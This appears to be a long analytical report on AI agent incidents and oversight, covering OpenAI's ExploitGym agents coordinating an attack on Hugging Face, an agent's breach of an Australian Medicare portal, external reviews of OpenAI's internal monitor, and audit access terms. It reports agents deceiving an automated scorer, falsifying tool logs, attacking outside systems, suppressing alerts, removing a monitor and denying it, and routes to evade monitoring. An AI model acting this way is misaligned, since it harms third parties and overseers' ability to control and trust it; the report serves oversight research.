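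They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The board operated for about five days within the period they studied, so the average was nearly 600 items an hour. A monitor that counted uploads to the package server might have detected the traffic, since agents were only supposed to download from it.

Most of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes that would count as correct answers, but they hesitated to submit them because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained the code properly.

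The agents put much of their effort into deceiving this scorer. One coordinated several lines of work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others sought out agents with little budget left and recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, and the codes the agents already had would have passed.

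OpenAI had given a different motive in July, saying the models were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. The independent account seems more convincing because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning over several days, and many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference has some practical importance because a company that believed its agents were after answers might respond by hiding the answers better, which would not have removed the motive the independent account describes.

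The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. They joined in because they thought the research would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least a few hours when the attack started, more than 90% soon took part, some perhaps only briefly.

A monitor that judges each agent separately would have difficulty recognizing this attack. One agent found working credentials, another reproduced a technique and others passed on the results, so no single trace contained the whole attack. But if responders had understood one alert about any of the 700 agents, they could have followed it to the board and from there to the rest.

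Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and say those agents were often unreliable, so the percentages they report are estimates. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they note. The scope is a larger limitation. They had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies, so the June 27 decision has had no independent scrutiny.

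### Testing the new safeguards in hindsight

OpenAI claims that its new monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and a monitor that could read this should have had little trouble flagging it.

However, the company acknowledges that hindsight has made this type of behaviour easier to find in old runs, and it gives no false positive rate for the monitor. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, the alert about Hugging Face would have been one of about 200, and staff might have dismissed it as they did the one in June.

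A day's notice is also less than OpenAI already had. The agents reached the internet on July 8, about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face, so the page in the replay probably followed some later step. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach and the July 5 alert six days before it, but neither led to a decision to stop. OpenAI's new rule of pausing when in doubt addresses this more directly than a faster monitor does. Even so, staff who concluded that "it's only the evaluation" might have counted the June alert as false.

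OpenAI's claims about its product safeguards need separate treatment. It reports two preliminary results:

- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company tested.
- Models' tendency to attack systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get.

The second result is more encouraging, because an agent that never attempts an attack needs no monitor to catch it. But OpenAI does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs. Very roughly, a hundredfold reduction would cut the 700 attackers to seven. Seven agents could hardly have organised anything on the same scale, but a single agent was able to find a way into Hugging Face.

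The result of auto-review depends on what happens after it flags an action. If it blocks only that action, the agent may try another route, and a replay cannot show this because the agents in old transcripts never encountered the block. Flagging most of the actions would be much more useful if a run stopped after a set number of flags, since nearly every attacking agent would reach that limit.

OpenAI also says that its cyber filters would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym as unsafe. This is almost certainly true but shows very little, because every ExploitGym task requires hacking. The filters would presumably have flagged the agents that stayed within the rules as well, so they could not have identified the ones that broke the rules.

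A fairer test would mix ordinary runs with incidents the monitor's designers had never seen, and report both missed incidents and false alarms. Ideally, someone outside the company would choose the incidents.

### Monitors within an agent's reach

A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's internal stores. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, notes that these included credentials for the tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

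OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials against the tool. But they had almost three hours in which they might have been able to feed it false data or turn off some of its sensors, depending on what the credentials permitted. If the agents had acted on June 27 as they did on July 19, the staff might never have received the alert they misjudged.

A monitor is independent if an agent that takes over the monitored system does not also gain control of the monitor. The monitor's passwords should therefore be stored where the research network cannot reach them. Two layers of monitoring are no longer independent if an agent can find the passwords for both in the same place. Alerts and logs should go immediately to storage that no agent can edit, and a second alarm should sound if a sensor stops reporting.

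OpenAI draws much the same lesson. It recommends overlapping controls that don't depend on each other, and assumes that models may attack those controls. These measures make a monitor more expensive to run and slower to change, which is a nuisance for researchers who adjust their systems daily. They still seem well worth it for a test in which models try to break into computers.

The agents also falsified records of their tool use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained commands that differed from the ones actually run. The examples they saw were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. The researchers may have missed subtler cases.

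OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may both be true if the logs accurately recorded false tool outputs. Such logs would be little help to an investigator who read only the commands and results. The chain of thought was more reliable here, because the agents made no apparent effort to disguise it and the transcripts showed the steps they took to set up the deception. Network records kept outside the agents' reach would provide a further check.

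### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and no alert led anyone to discover the break-in at the time. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual product safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It obtained both public and non-public data there, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament.

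This case is more worrying than ExploitGym in one respect, because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, so the nature of the test cannot explain its behaviour. The harm appears to have been smaller. OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the model had read parts of some program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence of access to patient records.

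The agent entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time, when it was still June 18 in the United States. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese both give the date as June 18. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI notified the government on September 10.

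Those dates show that OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The report then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. OpenAI had emailed it to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

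Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Both criticisms are fair. The 54 days were a failure of detection, which might be forgivable given the number of runs to search. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew which agency its agent had entered. It may have needed some of that time to verify the breach, but a short preliminary warning would have let Services Australia start closing the weakness in August.

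OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, was investigating it and could recognise the evidence at once. Services Australia did not know that anything had happened, so it could not ask questions, and the company whose agent had broken in alone decided when to notify it.

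## When the developer builds the monitor: the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI

OpenAI trained the agent that entered the Medicare portal, was responsible for monitoring it, and decided when to tell the Australian government. Any developer that monitors its own agents has similar conflicts of interest. It decides what counts as misconduct, how readily the monitor flags it and who hears about it, even though it has an interest in letting the work continue. The monitor often runs on the same model as the agent, or a close relative, so it may share the agent's blind spots or rate its behavior too favorably. Only the developer has the records needed to measure how often the monitor misses misconduct.

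In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its internal monitoring. Their findings are some of the best public evidence on how a developer's own monitor performs when someone else tests it.

### Who pays when the work stops

The earlier rule, to stop a run when the expected harm p × H exceeds the cost of stopping C, counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. A company that considers only its own losses will stop when

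p × s × H > C

where s is the share of the harm that the company expects to bear. In the earlier invented example, stopping was worthwhile once the probability of a break-in passed 0.5%. A company that expects to bear a fifth of the damage will wait until it passes 2.5%. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen.

A company's share of the harm depends partly on disclosure, which the company often controls. Once the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI faced investigations and paused some of its training, so it probably bore a good part of the harm. It would have borne much less if nobody had connected the attack with its agents.

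The same incentive affects less dramatic decisions, such as how sensitive to make the monitor and who receives its alerts. A more sensitive monitor produces more false alarms, and the company pays the people who investigate them. OpenAI sends its highest-priority alerts to its security and training teams. The training team knows best how to stop a run safely, but it also loses the most progress by stopping.

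OpenAI also rates the severity of its own incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes the two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. On October 3, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent suppressed automatic security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them too. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI did not put either incident in its most severe category.

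That rating is reasonable if severity means damage done, but it looks too low if severity includes what might have gone undetected while the monitor was missing. A regulator would probably want the second definition. Still, OpenAI itself made both incidents public, and a company that cared only about its short-term interests would have had little reason to do so.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, which also took part in the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise as a pilot with deep access. The two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They worked on OpenAI's devices,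 which stayed on the premises, and had an escort on site.

METR and Redwood focused on how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the system. These questions need to be answered before the monitor's miss rate is considered, because even a perfect monitor cannot flag problems in sessions it does not cover.

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, close to the 99.9% OpenAI had claimed for its coding agents in March. But "eligible" means only that the system was supposed to check the traffic, and for several months it did not check all of it.

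The reason was compaction. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically summarizes its earlier work to make room. The monitor skipped these events, which left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. Together, the two figures imply that the monitor covered roughly 89% of Codex traffic (0.992 × 0.9). The skipped traffic came from sessions long enough to need compaction, which also give an agent the most opportunity to go wrong.

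The gap was worse because the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user. An agent could therefore have postponed its check indefinitely by continuing to work. The researchers could not determine whether any agent had done this.

For agents using OpenAI's stronger models, coverage was lower and less certain, between 75% and 94%. If two specialists with access to the code and the engineers could not narrow this range below 19 percentage points, OpenAI itself may not have had an exact count of the agents it was running. A company needs that count before it can promise a regulator that it monitors all its agents.

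The review also found ways for an agent to defeat the monitoring or escape its limits:

- an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor
- a possible route past the Codex sandbox and auto-review, after which the agent could do anything its user could
- two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents

An agent could have done these things, and the researchers did not report that any had. But before the review began, OpenAI's agents had already escaped a sandbox without help, and in October two of them weakened their monitoring during ordinary coding work. METR argued in an October post that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. By that standard, an agent should not be able to change the two settings, however good its reasons seem.

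OpenAI's engineers had spotted the compaction problem before the researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the visit. They were also already expanding the system. The review covered the system only as it stood on and before July 21, when it did not yet monitor reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI added those in August.

In March, METR had published the results of a similar exercise, a three-week test of some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in which one staff member discovered several new vulnerabilities. The two successful attempts suggest that developers' internal tests leave weaknesses that an outsider can find within weeks. They do not show that either company was careless, because skilled testers nearly always find something in complex software.

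### Sixty-one pages and a summary

METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organizations agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. OpenAI used this right to remove details of the exploit that hid agents' actions.

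Publishing the steps of an exploit would help attackers, and a future model might learn them from its training data. These are good reasons to keep the steps secret, but they apply much less to how serious the exploit was or how long it had been possible.

More importantly, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR had better terms in its other 2026 work. Wijk and colleagues could state that they had noted every important redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement about all four companies.

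A statement like that reveals no secrets, and it lets a reader trust that the published conclusions would still hold if the missing pages were published. Without one, the reader has to trust the company as well as the evaluators. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. Cautious terms were reasonable for a pilot, but a regulator should not accept a review done under the same terms as evidence that a monitor works.

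OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not evaluated that claim. OpenAI's later description of its system is consistent with some repairs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company now checks internal Codex agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise earlier work. An agent could no longer postpone a check forever by continuing to work, because it would eventually fill its memory and have to summarise.

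It could still delay one for a while. At the end of October, OpenAI was only "moving towards" checks at least every 30 minutes. Any such wait adds to the 30 minutes the company allows between a flag and an alert.

Checking the repairs would have taken the researchers much less work than finding the flaws, because they already knew how to exploit each weakness and could have tried it again. A right to retest would add little work to any agreement of this kind, and it would provide evidence of whether the flaws were fixed, rather than just the developer's assurance that they were.

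### Whether models go easy on their own kind

A monitor can fail because it is lenient towards a model like itself, or because it makes the same mistakes as the model it monitors. Hiding which model produced the work might reduce leniency, but it would not help the monitor catch a mistake that both models make.

Most research on leniency concerns written answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to compare their own summaries of news articles with those by people and other models. GPT-4 picked out its own work with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias.

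A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the scores that nine AI judges and human experts gave to more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality justified. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family, so a developer might not solve the problem by using an older or smaller model of its own.

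In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges of mathematics, factual questions and programming, where their judgments can be compared with a correct answer. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were right. However, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Letting the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this harmful preference.

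A strong model will judge most actions well, and reasoning helps it further. But a strong judge of the same kind as the agent seems least reliable on the actions the agent got wrong, which are the ones that matter for monitoring.

Only some of this research deals with what agents do. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors of coding and tool use. Monitors more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared as something they had just done in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a monitor that it had written the action did not produce the effect by itself.

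This suggests that a company should never ask an agent to review its own work in the same conversation. A separate session with the same model is safer. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer work separately from the main agent, so the strongest form of this bias probably does not apply to them.

### Making the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are harder to avoid. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

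Those were mostly test questions, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over to agents' misconduct. But agents and monitors do show signs of a shared weakness in judging permission. OpenAI said that both agents that weakened its monitoring in October had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Claude Code's classifier also tended to err by assuming that the user had agreed to an action. A monitor that interprets an instruction as loosely as the agent does will approve the action for the same bad reason.

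The monitor and the agent can share inputs as well as weaknesses. OpenAI's reviewing model receives the context that the agent had when it acted. This helps it judge what the agent knew, but also exposes it to any misleading document that confused the agent. Anthropic made the opposite trade-off when it hid tool results from its classifier.

A monitor might also deliberately protect another copy of itself. Commenters raised this concern as soon as OpenAI described its system in March, since a scheming model would presumably not report its own scheming. None of the experiments above tests for such collusion, and OpenAI had found no real cases of scheming by March. The evidence for ordinary bias and shared mistakes is much stronger, and either one makes a monitor's approval of another copy less reliable than it appears.

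### The case for the developer's own monitor

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody else can monitor their agents as well. The developer has the complete trace, including the raw chain of thought, while outsiders often receive only an edited version. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), is that reasoning left free of training pressure may be unfit for users to see, so a company may show them a summary instead.

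An outside monitor that read only the summary of a model's chain of thought would miss some of the useful evidence in the full version, and it could not run activation probes. A developer could give outsiders the full chain of thought and the model's activations, but it would have to share some of its most valuable secrets.

The developer's strongest model may also be the best monitor, because a less capable model might miss a subtle flaw in a long program. This advantage is smaller when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. In experiments OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger reasoning model because its reasoning often included an explicit plan to cheat. But as models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, a weak monitor will find less evidence there.

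OpenAI also has older models read each internal coding run, but this is only a partial safeguard. Older models may share the family bias, and companies often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which may pass on the larger models' faults.

Developers also have a strong interest in catching agents that damage the developers' own systems, such as one that deletes a colleague's code. They have less incentive to catch agents that harm others. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack only after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI. That may have been a coincidence, but it is consistent with these incentives and suggests that outside scrutiny is most useful for harm to outsiders.

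### What could be done about it

A developer could add a monitor built on another company's model. This would reduce family bias and might reveal mistakes that the developer's own models share. It would help even if the two monitors' errors were not fully independent. Suppose the developer's monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful runs, and the added monitor misses half of those too because they are hard to detect. The added monitor would still catch the other five, which is a large improvement if the developer can afford it.

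The main obstacle is confidentiality, since few developers would send a rival the complete traces of their research. They could keep the traces in-house by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Such a model would probably be weaker than the developer's best, so it makes sense as an addition to the existing monitor rather than a replacement. This arrangement would also leave the developer in charge of the alerts.

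Outside test cases deal more directly with the problem of measurement. An independent tester inserts harmful runs into ordinary traffic without telling the people who operate the monitor which ones they are. The tester knows how many there were, so the miss rate is easy to calculate. If the monitor catches all of 300 such runs, the true miss rate for attacks of that kind is very probably below 1%. (A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of tests.)

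Apollo Research's exercise on Claude Code, with some attacks withheld from the developer, shows how this can work. But such a result applies only to the kinds of attack the tester thought of, and a capable agent might recognise that a scenario is artificial. The test cases also lose their value once the developer has seen them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

Developers could publish miss rates as well, and OpenAI already does part of what this requires. Its probes check much of its traffic first, and the company also sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the reviewing model. Multiplying the number of problems found in that sample by 20 gives an estimate of how many the probes missed.

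The estimate can be very rough when harm is rare. If the probes catch 60 harmful runs and the 5% sample contains two more, the best estimate is that the probes missed 40, a miss rate of 40%. But two in the sample is compatible with anything from about 5 to about 144 missed runs, so the true miss rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 71%.

This kind of sampling also measures only how well the probes work. The reviewing model checks the sample, so a run that both it and the probes would miss goes undetected. The sample also excludes internal Codex agents and the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. To estimate what the whole system misses, people would have to read a random selection of the sessions that every layer had cleared. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, a random selection of 1,000 would probably contain no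 harmful sessions.

Published miss rates are therefore most useful when an outside tester chooses the test cases and explains the choice. Otherwise a company could improve its figure by making the test easier.

The most radical remedy is to have a third party run the monitor. The developer, which loses out when agents are stopped, would then no longer control the sensitivity setting, the severity ratings or the choice of whom to alert. But this would also create a second place where attackers could steal the developer's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but an organisation holding every trace from a leading developer would be a far more attractive target.

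A third-party monitor would not be fully independent either. It could monitor only the traffic that the developer sent it, and OpenAI's uncertain coverage figures show that some traffic might be left out by accident. If the developer could end the arrangement at will, the monitor would also have a reason to avoid annoying the developer. Critics made a similar complaint about the August investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI controlled access and redactions.

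A modest version seems more promising. The developer would keep running the monitor but automatically send an outside body a copy of each serious alert and a record of what the developer's staff decided. The outside body would need the full traces only if it had questions. Under this arrangement, someone with no stake in the test schedule would have learned on June 27 that agents were using a forbidden message board and that OpenAI was letting the run continue. It would not help with problems the monitor missed, so it should be combined with outside test cases.

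### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Aviation has decades of experience with companies checking their own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. At Boeing, for example, these employees are on the company's payroll but represent the FAA when they approve a design or a test. The reasons for this arrangement are much like those for letting AI developers build their own monitors. Boeing has the engineers and the data, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to do all the work itself.

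The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a faulty sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Several findings in the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft resemble the conflicts in AI monitoring.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed representatives who checked its work, and nearly four in ten said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots, in a simulator, had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Key FAA officials did not know that the company later made MCAS more powerful.

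The closest parallel is an alert on Boeing's 737 MAX that was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the airflow disagreed. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that it did not work on most of the aircraft. The company decided that this did not affect safety, planned to fix it in a later software update, and told the FAA only after the first crash. Boeing had found the fault, rated its severity and chosen when to report it, just as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

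Congress kept the system of delegation but changed its terms. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at the largest manufacturers, and prohibits those manufacturers from interfering with the employees' work. The FAA also took back some inspections, checking each new 737 MAX itself from 2019, and each new 787 from 2022, before issuing the final safety certificate. In September 2025 it began to return part of this work to Boeing, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

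Those reforms suggest what a regulator might ask of an AI developer. The staff who run the monitor could have a legal duty to report to the regulator, and protection from managers who want a test to continue. The developer could be required to report every known fault in the monitor, including those it considers minor. Its freedom to check itself could depend on its record.

The comparison with aviation has limits. An aircraft design stays much the same for years, so the FAA can study it before anyone flies, but OpenAI had begun replacing its system before METR and Redwood finished testing it. A crash is also impossible to hide, whereas an agent's intrusion may go unnoticed for months, which makes it harder to know when a developer should no longer be trusted.

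The legal position differs even more. Boeing's representatives exercised authority that belonged to the FAA, and the FAA could withdraw it. OpenAI built its internal monitor on its own initiative, and METR and Redwood reviewed it at OpenAI's invitation. They could report what they found, within agreed limits, but they could not require OpenAI to fix problems or give them access again to check the fixes.

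## Embedded evaluators and the terms of audit access

METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitor because OpenAI let them read its code and question its engineers. Audit access, meaning what an outside assessor may see and use, limits what the assessor can find. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised close to an employee's level of access to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company. By late November the two companies had announced or begun work with five organisations, on terms that differ widely.

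### From queries to staff interviews

An assessor with query (black-box) access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. For the bank's account-opening agent, the assessor could submit a hundred forged passports and count how many the agent accepts. With access to the model's internals (white-box access), the assessor could also study the numbers the model computes when examining each passport, or retrain a copy to remove its usual restraint and see what it does. With access to documents, traces, code and staff, the assessor could learn how the developer trained the model, what results the developer's own tests produced and what employees did about them.

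In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An assessor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a bad answer doesn't show what caused it. Access to the model's internals allows stronger attacks and better explanations, while documents and code help the assessor decide where to look. The paper also proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

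That argument about models applies even more strongly to monitors. A customer can see when a monitor blocks an action, but not when someone dismisses an alert it raised. Someone who could only send the model questions would not have seen OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its agents continue.

Testing a finished model is also less reliable because models can notice when they are in a test. Partly for this reason, Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. It therefore proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training tasks and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

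After the Hugging Face intrusion, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final version could not have caught such incidents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This seems right. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a test before release would not have covered it.

### Grading an audit

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of queries to a permanent presence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from time-bounded audits at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4. The levels would let an insurer or regulator judge how far to rely on a company's claim to have passed an audit. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitor would presumably rank near the bottom, since it covered the system as it stood on one date. METR's spring 2026 report on four developers was a little closer to continuous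 verification, because METR assessed whole companies instead of single models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

A grade still leaves out much that a reader needs to know. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluations, recommends that reports disclose who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. Readers could then see immediately whether the company had picked the auditor or edited the text.

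Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the institute, thinks investors may insist on audits, and that a listed company without them could face lawsuits if a safety failure reduced its share price. Regulation or an international agreement could also compel companies to accept audits. Investors seem a poor substitute for regulation here, because they care most about harm that affects the company's finances and have less reason to worry about an intrusion that nobody would trace back to the company.

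Before September 2026, developers mostly controlled what outsiders published about unreleased models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said evaluators could publish freely about models already in use but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. It also had the final say over what its system cards included. That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them.

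Evaluators could nevertheless disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* states that Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that can refuse to give an opinion has some independence, though it is still judging whatever the company chose to provide.

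### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 that called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

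Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports.

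Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. METR has also put a six-person team into Anthropic with employee-level access, according to security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag in October. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the model evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and with Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

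The table sets out the reported terms.

| Evaluator and company | Who pays | People and duration | What they see | Are monitoring systems included? | Redaction and publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Access like an employee's is the aim; details were unsettled in October | Not reported | Anthropic may approve reports by evaluators new to it |
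| METR at Anthropic | METR planned to use its own funds | Six people; duration not reported | Employee-level access | Not reported | Anthropic says evaluators it already knows decide what to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | Six people, four months | Selected models, intermediate versions, training data, some source code and approved staff | Yes, with the behaviour they flagged | OpenAI may redact confidential material; Apollo will publish two reports |
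| METR at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Monitoring records for that run; a broader test awaits agreement | OpenAI may redact confidential material before METR publishes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests, their results and approved researchers | Not among the listed materials | OpenAI may redact; no public results on internal-only models |
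| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Models' internals during training | Goodfire uses its own platform to monitor training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI's four agreements divide the work by subject. Apollo has the broadest question, which is whether a model could secretly work against its developer and escape detection. The concern is not hypothetical, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left instructions for its later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, lists the claims that Apollo will check:

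- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting oversight.
- Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

The claim about internal use may be the hardest to verify. Apollo will get the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but the published list does not mention sessions that the monitors cleared, where any misses would be. METR is better placed to find misses, at least for one training run, because it may sample the agents' records directly. It will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors overlooked.

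Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment. This is useful to a regulator, since a company can pass all its own tests if they are too easy. Goodfire's role is closer to technical consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug training runs, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### What a reader can infer when something is missing

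Apollo's rules on publication are the most detailed of the six. Its reports will set out methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

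Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor fails to recognise commands written in a certain code. Apollo could omit the code from its report at OpenAI's request and still state that the monitor has a serious gap and that some evidence has been left out.

Wijk and colleagues gave such an explanation in the redaction statement on their Hugging Face report. These explanations are most useful if evaluators always give them, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a report without one is complete.

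A redaction statement cannot cover information the evaluator never saw. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten intellectual property. Apollo can list the questions these refusals left unanswered, but only those it knew to ask. For example, someone reviewing OpenAI's monitor in June might never have asked about the agents' message board.

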